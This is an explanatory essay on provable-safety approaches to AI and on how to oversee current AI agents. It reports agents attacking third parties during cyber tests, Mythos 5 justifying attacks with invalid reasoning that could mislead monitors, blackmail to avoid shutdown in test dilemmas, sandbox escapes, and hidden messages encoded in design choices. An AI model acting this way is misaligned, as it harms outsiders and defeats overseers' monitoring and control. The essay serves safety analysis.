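Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the most worrying scenarios, the world must be predictable enough for people to create a sufficiently accurate world model.

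The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports part of this, since under its conditions an agent that succeeds at long goals must encode an accurate model of its surroundings. However, an attacker needs to know less than a verifier. An AI breaking into a company's computers needs only one route that works and can change course when something unexpected happens, while a proof that the company is secure has to cover every route. If the surroundings can respond to each of 20 steps in two ways, the AI can plan for the most likely sequence of responses, but a proof has to cover about a million sequences.

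Even if the AI contains an accurate world model, people have to extract it and have some reason to trust it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that this is realistic, because an AI's world model will probably form a separate module with a consistent format and concepts that people recognize. The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers recovered a good map from one of the Manhattan taxi networks but not the other, and they had the true map for comparison. Overseers of an advanced AI usually won't have a true model to compare against.

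An AI could write a world model in readable code. People could compare its predictions with measurements, but most measurements come from ordinary conditions rather than catastrophes. An untrustworthy AI could write a model that is accurate everywhere except in the one situation it intends to exploit.

Supporters of the approach would therefore have narrow AI systems help human experts audit the whole model. This reduces the danger, but it may be slow, and parts of a competitive system may be impossible to audit. Skalse, a lead author of the 2024 proposal, expects developers will probably have to allow some uninterpretable components in some domains. A readable program for a task may not exist, or may be too hard to find even with AI's help.

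### Proving that DNA is harmless

Proofs are hardest to obtain where scientists lack both the laws and the data. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, co-authors of the 2024 proposal, had earlier suggested provably safe machines for synthesizing DNA. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

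A faithful simulation of a human body would be an enormous undertaking. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. The simulation would also need a starting state. A map of one-millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, takes up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 1.4 billion terabytes. AI may speed up the science, but the simulation would still need measurements that nobody has made.

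Supporters reply that safety doesn't require such precision. A virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anyone. Scientists could in principle compare each protein the virus produces with each protein on the surface of human cells, modeling only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no combination lets the virus in, it can't cause an infection, whatever happens in the rest of the body. This check is an over-approximation, because it would also reject useful gene therapies that have to enter cells. But it covers only one kind of harm, since a DNA sequence can also code for a toxin.

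In a more modest version, people make the biological judgments. A safety board lists the permitted sequences, and engineers prove that the machine can't make any others. This proof concerns only software and hardware, but the engineers still have to make sure that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that reveals tampering, because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

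Supporters don't promise certainty. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody will have enough information to prove that an unfortunate coincidence won't cause one. Those bounds depend on the model's probabilities, which may be inaccurate for events that have never happened.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving safety relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why.

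But moving a problem can make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Engineers can check a braking model on a test track, even if they can't interpret a driving network's weights. With the list of DNA sequences, a board handles the biological question, and it can take its time and refuse anything unfamiliar. The objection is stronger against an AI that gives advice on any subject, because a model of everything that could follow from its advice might be as complicated as the AI.

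Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. This is a serious problem for proofs about the network itself, but it matters less for a gatekeeper, which checks the network's proposals.

### How much does the model have to know?

In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic considered an AI that writes software. The world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with a security hole that no human has discovered. A cautious model that couldn't tell the two apart would have to reject all code. The critic concluded that the model would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI.

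A defender replied that the model has to predict only what the specification mentions. Engineers don't need to model the climate to prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength, or model a program's users to prove that it will finish within a time limit. Checking a rule that the AI must never tamper with a certain sensor might also require only a small model.

The critic agreed that such checks are useful, but asked which properties engineers could check with a world model that they can't check with existing tools. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body, which engineers could use to check whether a new drug is harmful even if the AI that designed it had learned many things the model doesn't include.

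The drug example depends on biological knowledge that scientists don't yet have, so the critic's question remains largely open. The most promising cases are probably systems too complicated for today's tools that still follow well-understood rules, such as power grids and some supply chains. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has paid for attempts to build applications for such systems. Success there would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the approach works for an AI with unrestricted internet access.

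### Can a model account for persuasion?

Over-approximation works for pedestrians because a person can move only so fast, but there is no comparable limit on what a person might do after reading a message. If the model includes every possible reaction, it includes harmful reactions to every message, and the gatekeeper has to block every message. If the model leaves some reactions out, somebody has to know that no message could produce them, which would require a theory of persuasion that nobody has.

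Defenders of the approach mostly accept this, and don't recommend the approach for chatbots. They would restrict the most capable systems to problems with a formal answer, and limit how much information the answer can carry. Suppose the gatekeeper requires a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information, apart from anything it encodes in when it responds.

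Most design problems have many acceptable answers. If 1,024 bridge designs meet a specification, an AI can convey up to 10 bits of information by choosing one. A design with thousands of free details could contain a long hidden message. Engineers can cap the number of bits, but they would also have to consider less direct influence, such as a design that makes its owners dependent on the AI for repairs.

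These limits would exclude much of what people now use AI for. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so researchers would still need another way to handle the risks of those tasks.

### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, is developing Scientist AI, a world model that has no goals of its own. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that Bengio launched the organization LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million to speed up work on Scientist AI, according to Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*.

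Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. It should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by combining prior beliefs with the data. Most text enters the data as a record of what someone claimed, for example that a certain author called a drug safe, and the Predictor must still estimate whether the drug is safe. This should teach it to explain what people write, including their goals and lies, without imitating them.

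Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects. If a model that forecasts bank failures were trained on the results of its own published forecasts, it might learn that predicting a collapse helps cause one, which makes the forecast accurate. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and forbid developers from choosing between versions based on what happened after deployment.

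Any agent would run in separate code that people can audit, with the Predictor as a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The code queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with the patch and without it, and blocks the patch if the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold. If the probability is 0.2% with the patch and 0.1% without it, the odds roughly double, so the difference is about 0.7 (ln 2), and a threshold of 0.5 would block the patch.

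The safety argument concerns harms that require either very large errors or many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues prove that:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion.

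Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because random errors rarely add up to a harmful plan. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. Both claims are plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C, so applying it to a real system requires justifying that limit.

The theorem's guarantee also relies on the posterior's estimate of harm, which can be wrong. If the data contain nothing about a new pathogen, an honest Predictor might approve 20 dangerous experiments in a row because it lacks the same information each time. Bengio and colleagues exclude such gaps in knowledge from their guarantee, along with misuse, malicious queries and the safety of agents that others build on the Predictor. They have specified what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but have not yet provided a complete algorithm for it.

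Researchers disagree about how well the Bayesian approach handles unfamiliar situations. The critic in the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that it would do much better than an ensemble of ordinary networks, and asked how a system that has to be cautious about a million different models could act. The defender replied that any particular floor plan for a random building is extremely unlikely, but one can still be almost certain that the building has a door. This reasoning helps when the models agree on what matters for safety, though they may share the same mistake.

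The critic also doubted that a predictor can be entirely free of agency, because reasoning well requires choosing what to think about. Scientist AI leaves many of these choices to the surrounding code, which people can inspect. But Hatfield-Dodds observes that a user can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop, by asking which action would be best and having a program carry out the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor this way.

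An auditor could ask Scientist AI about any statement in ordinary language and read the intermediate claims behind an answer. But the Predictor would still be a network, and might encode beliefs that it can't express in words. Dalrymple and colleagues place this kind of model at Level 2, or at Level 4 if it passes further checks. *AI Safety* recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls.

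### LeCun's planning agents

Yann LeCun also wants AI to use a world model, but to choose actions with it. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that plans like a model predictive controller, but with a learned model. A cost module scores the predicted states. Engineers fix part of the cost in advance, and learning can't change it. LeCun has since called some of these fixed costs guardrails.

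If the planner enforces a guardrail as a strict constraint, every plan it selects satisfies that constraint according to the model. If the guardrail is only a penalty, the planner can still select plans that risk violating it. For example, if finishing a task earns 10 points and injuring someone loses 1,000, the agent will accept a predicted injury risk of up to 1%.

Either way, the guarantee covers only the states the model predicts. The guardrail has to detect an injury from the model's internal representation of a state, and the search for plans that score well favours those whose dangers the model misses. In LeCun's paper, the agent can also turn familiar plans into a fast policy that acts without planning, so a guardrail that operates only during planning wouldn't constrain that policy.

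The design would let auditors see which cost functions the engineers chose and replay the predictions behind a decision, which they can't do with a purely end-to-end agent. It would not prove that the predictions are right. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to pursue world models, but that research from LeCun's circle in May 2026 found current models of this type brittle.

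In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the remaining risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) reports that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments that were supposed to contain the agents.

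If that diagnosis is right, a better sandbox would have helped regardless of the kind of AI inside it. Engineers can also use a small explicit model to check a narrow specification, such as a rule that data may leave a computer only through one channel.

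## What can overseers of today's AI agents take from this?

An AI agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the results so far, then writes a message or a command. A program carries out the command and returns the result. The model is therefore a learned policy, like the driving networks, except that its observations and actions are mostly text. The loop contains no separate world model that an overseer could query, and nobody has written one for the agent's surroundings, which may include a company's computers, the internet and the people who use them. An overseer has no equivalent of the equations of motion that let Bak and Tran trace aircraft backward from a collision.

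Agents do have one advantage over cars. Much of what they produce, such as computer code, has an exact meaning, so a program can check it before anyone uses it.

### What developers offer as evidence

Developers support their safety claims mostly with evaluations, in which they put a model in a prepared situation and count how often it misbehaves. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also run evaluations. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed instances. This result puts a likely upper limit on how often the models would sabotage research in similar situations. Audits search more freely for bad behaviour, often with another AI model as the auditor, so the strength of a clean audit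 as evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

Monitoring examines what agents have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard a thorough search can be. The company scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The scan missed some records, and a fourth case turned up in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as serious. This is good evidence about past behaviour if the search could recognise a break-in, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave safely on its next task.

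The US standards agency NIST (2026) has announced a proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and argues that the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a written argument. Suppose a developer argues that an agent breaks its rules in 1% of tasks and that a monitor catches 90% of violations, so only 0.1% of tasks contain an unnoticed violation. This figure is right only if the monitor catches the agent's real violations at the same rate as the examples used to test it.

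Overseers often can't insist on seeing any of this. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI oversight, including a lack of independent checks on safety claims and a lack of safety evidence before release.

### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

All these kinds of evidence depend on how far behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their tests on average.

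They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to 3%, and adding more of these lowered it to about 1%. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. These worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth of the text.

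Training on lookalike dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on lookalike dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. An overseer who sees a good test score should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on similar cases.

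They also have a plausible explanation for the original failures, which is distribution shift. Nearly all of the model's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, while the dilemmas required it to act by using tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped somewhat, even though the model never needed the tools there. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

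Training can generalise, but developers can't yet rely on it to do so. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. Its *Incident Report* states that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s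 incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. A small evaluation could have missed the problem, since a model that misbehaves in 9 of 43 runs has about a 10% chance of completing ten runs without an incident.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. During a long task, software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

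With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

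Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't know enough about the training to test this. The explanation fits Kutasov and colleagues' findings about conversations and tools. In either case, an overseer can't find out what an agent will do by asking it what would be right.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

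Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Suppose the agent in the safety case gives a false excuse for half of its violations, and the monitor accepts every one. Then at least 0.5% of tasks contain an unnoticed violation, which is five times the developer's figure.

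The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour is. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
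| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 had better reasons for stopping, though it may also have recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models considered this much more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. It attacked anyway, and the attacks would have been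 out of scope even in a simulation.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest public attempt to replace this kind of evidence with proofs is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British funding agency ARIA. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

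In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. The phase would have paid a team to develop AI that could use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary commercial models now seemed likely to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the money. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser.

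In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

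Neither reason is evidence that gatekeepers can't work. Better AI makes proofs easier to find, and the lack of agreement is a political obstacle. But because of the change, the programme will provide less evidence, at least for now, on whether people can build trustworthy models of complicated physical systems.

Software is an easier place to start. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, argues that the ways to attack a system purely by sending it data are limited and can in principle be fully described. This claim does not cover attacks that trick people or tamper with the software a system depends on, the kind Mythos 5 attempted. The call estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of cyberattack costs.

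ARIA plans to fund three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. One possible project is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The teams will work in eight-week cycles. Six weeks into each cycle, an independent team will spend a week trying to break their software, because the specification may be incomplete or an assumption may fail in use.

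So far the programme has mostly produced groundwork. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some teams designing languages for world models have finished and others are still working. A project called SAILS interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. It is now developing tools with companies.

### Proofs about software people use

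AI companies have meanwhile verified more real software than people could have by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They cover the compiled code that the computer runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

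*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a similar proof for the core encryption of the messaging app Signal. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

Researchers are also considering how to secure the software that AI runs on. In June 2026, Sarma, Irving and colleagues published a survey of formal-methods experts for RAND. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the survey asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this software. RAND is also paying for a practical test. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to use AI to help verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up encrypted connections. The team has to finish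 much faster than people could by hand.

### An agent that submits a proof with its code

An overseer can also ask a coding agent to prove that its code is correct. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) prefers this to having people review the code. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so the overseer doesn't have to trust the agent or understand the proof.

The overseer does have to understand what the agent proved. Suppose a bank asks an agent for a program that transfers money from one customer, the payer, to another, the payee. The bank's engineers start with a simple specification and add a condition whenever they notice a gap. Each row of the table includes the conditions from the rows above it.

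| Condition added to the specification | A bad program that still satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The total of all balances stays the same | Does nothing |
| The payer's balance falls by the amount, and the payee's rises by it | Also moves £5 from a third customer to a fourth |
| All other balances stay the same | Accepts an amount of −£100, which takes £100 from the payee |
| The transfer goes ahead exactly when the amount is positive and the payer has enough money; otherwise nothing changes | Lets anyone order a payment from anyone else's account |

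The proof checker would be right to accept every one of these programs, because each satisfies its specification. Someone has to notice that the last version leaves out who ordered the payment. If the engineers add that the payer must have approved it, they also have to define approval, and a payment made with a stolen password might meet their definition.

AI can help people review a specification. Ammann wants tools that look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions in a specification, much as the right-hand column does. But people have to decide which of these cases matter.

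They also have to keep control of the specification, because an agent that writes its own could choose one that is easy to prove, or add an assumption that makes the proof trivial. The bank should therefore approve the specification first, have software confirm that the agent proved exactly that statement, and check the list of assumptions the proof uses.

The proof also relies on a model of the computer. Suppose the model treats balances as whole numbers of any size, but the program stores them in pence as 32-bit numbers, which can't go above about £21.5 million. A customer with £21.4 million who receives £200,000 could end up with a negative balance. Proofs about compiled code can rule out such errors, but Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that these proofs still depend on models of the processor and the operating system. Keles recommends that people stop calling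 software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have verified. An overseer should ask for the same precision, because a banking program with a proof that it never crashes could still pay the wrong person.

### Limits and monitors

A proof about code covers only the code the agent hands over. While writing the transfer program, the agent could still email a customer or copy the bank's records. The overseer therefore needs limits on the agent's actions too, such as a list of computers it may contact or a maximum it may spend. These limits need no world model if they concern only the agent's own commands, just as a cap on a car's acceleration needs no model of the road. They must cover all agents together, because 1,000 agents that may each spend £50 can spend £50,000 in total.

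Software outside the model has to enforce the limits, because an instruction may not be enough. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when its own summary included an instruction not to. Blocking access to the internet would have prevented the July incident regardless of the model's reasoning.

Someone also has to check that the limits work. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A short program could have tested this assumption by trying to reach an outside address before each run and cancelling the run if it got through. The overseer can ask the developer to list all such assumptions and explain how it monitors each one.

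Physical systems need both proofs and monitors. In the earlier example of an AI that schedules power stations, the lines may carry less power in hot weather than the engineers' model assumes. Ammann's programme includes tools that compare new measurements with the model while a system runs. If a line gets hotter than predicted, the operator can switch to a more cautious schedule before the line fails.

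For work with no formal specification, such as answering customers' letters, the overseer has to rely on statistics. Samples from real use are better evidence than prepared tests, because if reviewers choose letters at random after the agent has written them, the agent can't behave well only in the letters they will check. If reviewers find no serious error in 3,000 letters, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the letters from that period contain a serious error they would have recognised. An agent that writes a million letters a day could still send up to 1,000 letters with such errors every day. Sampling is therefore useful where the company can correct mistakes afterwards, but it is too weak for actions such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records. The company should block those actions or have a person approve them.
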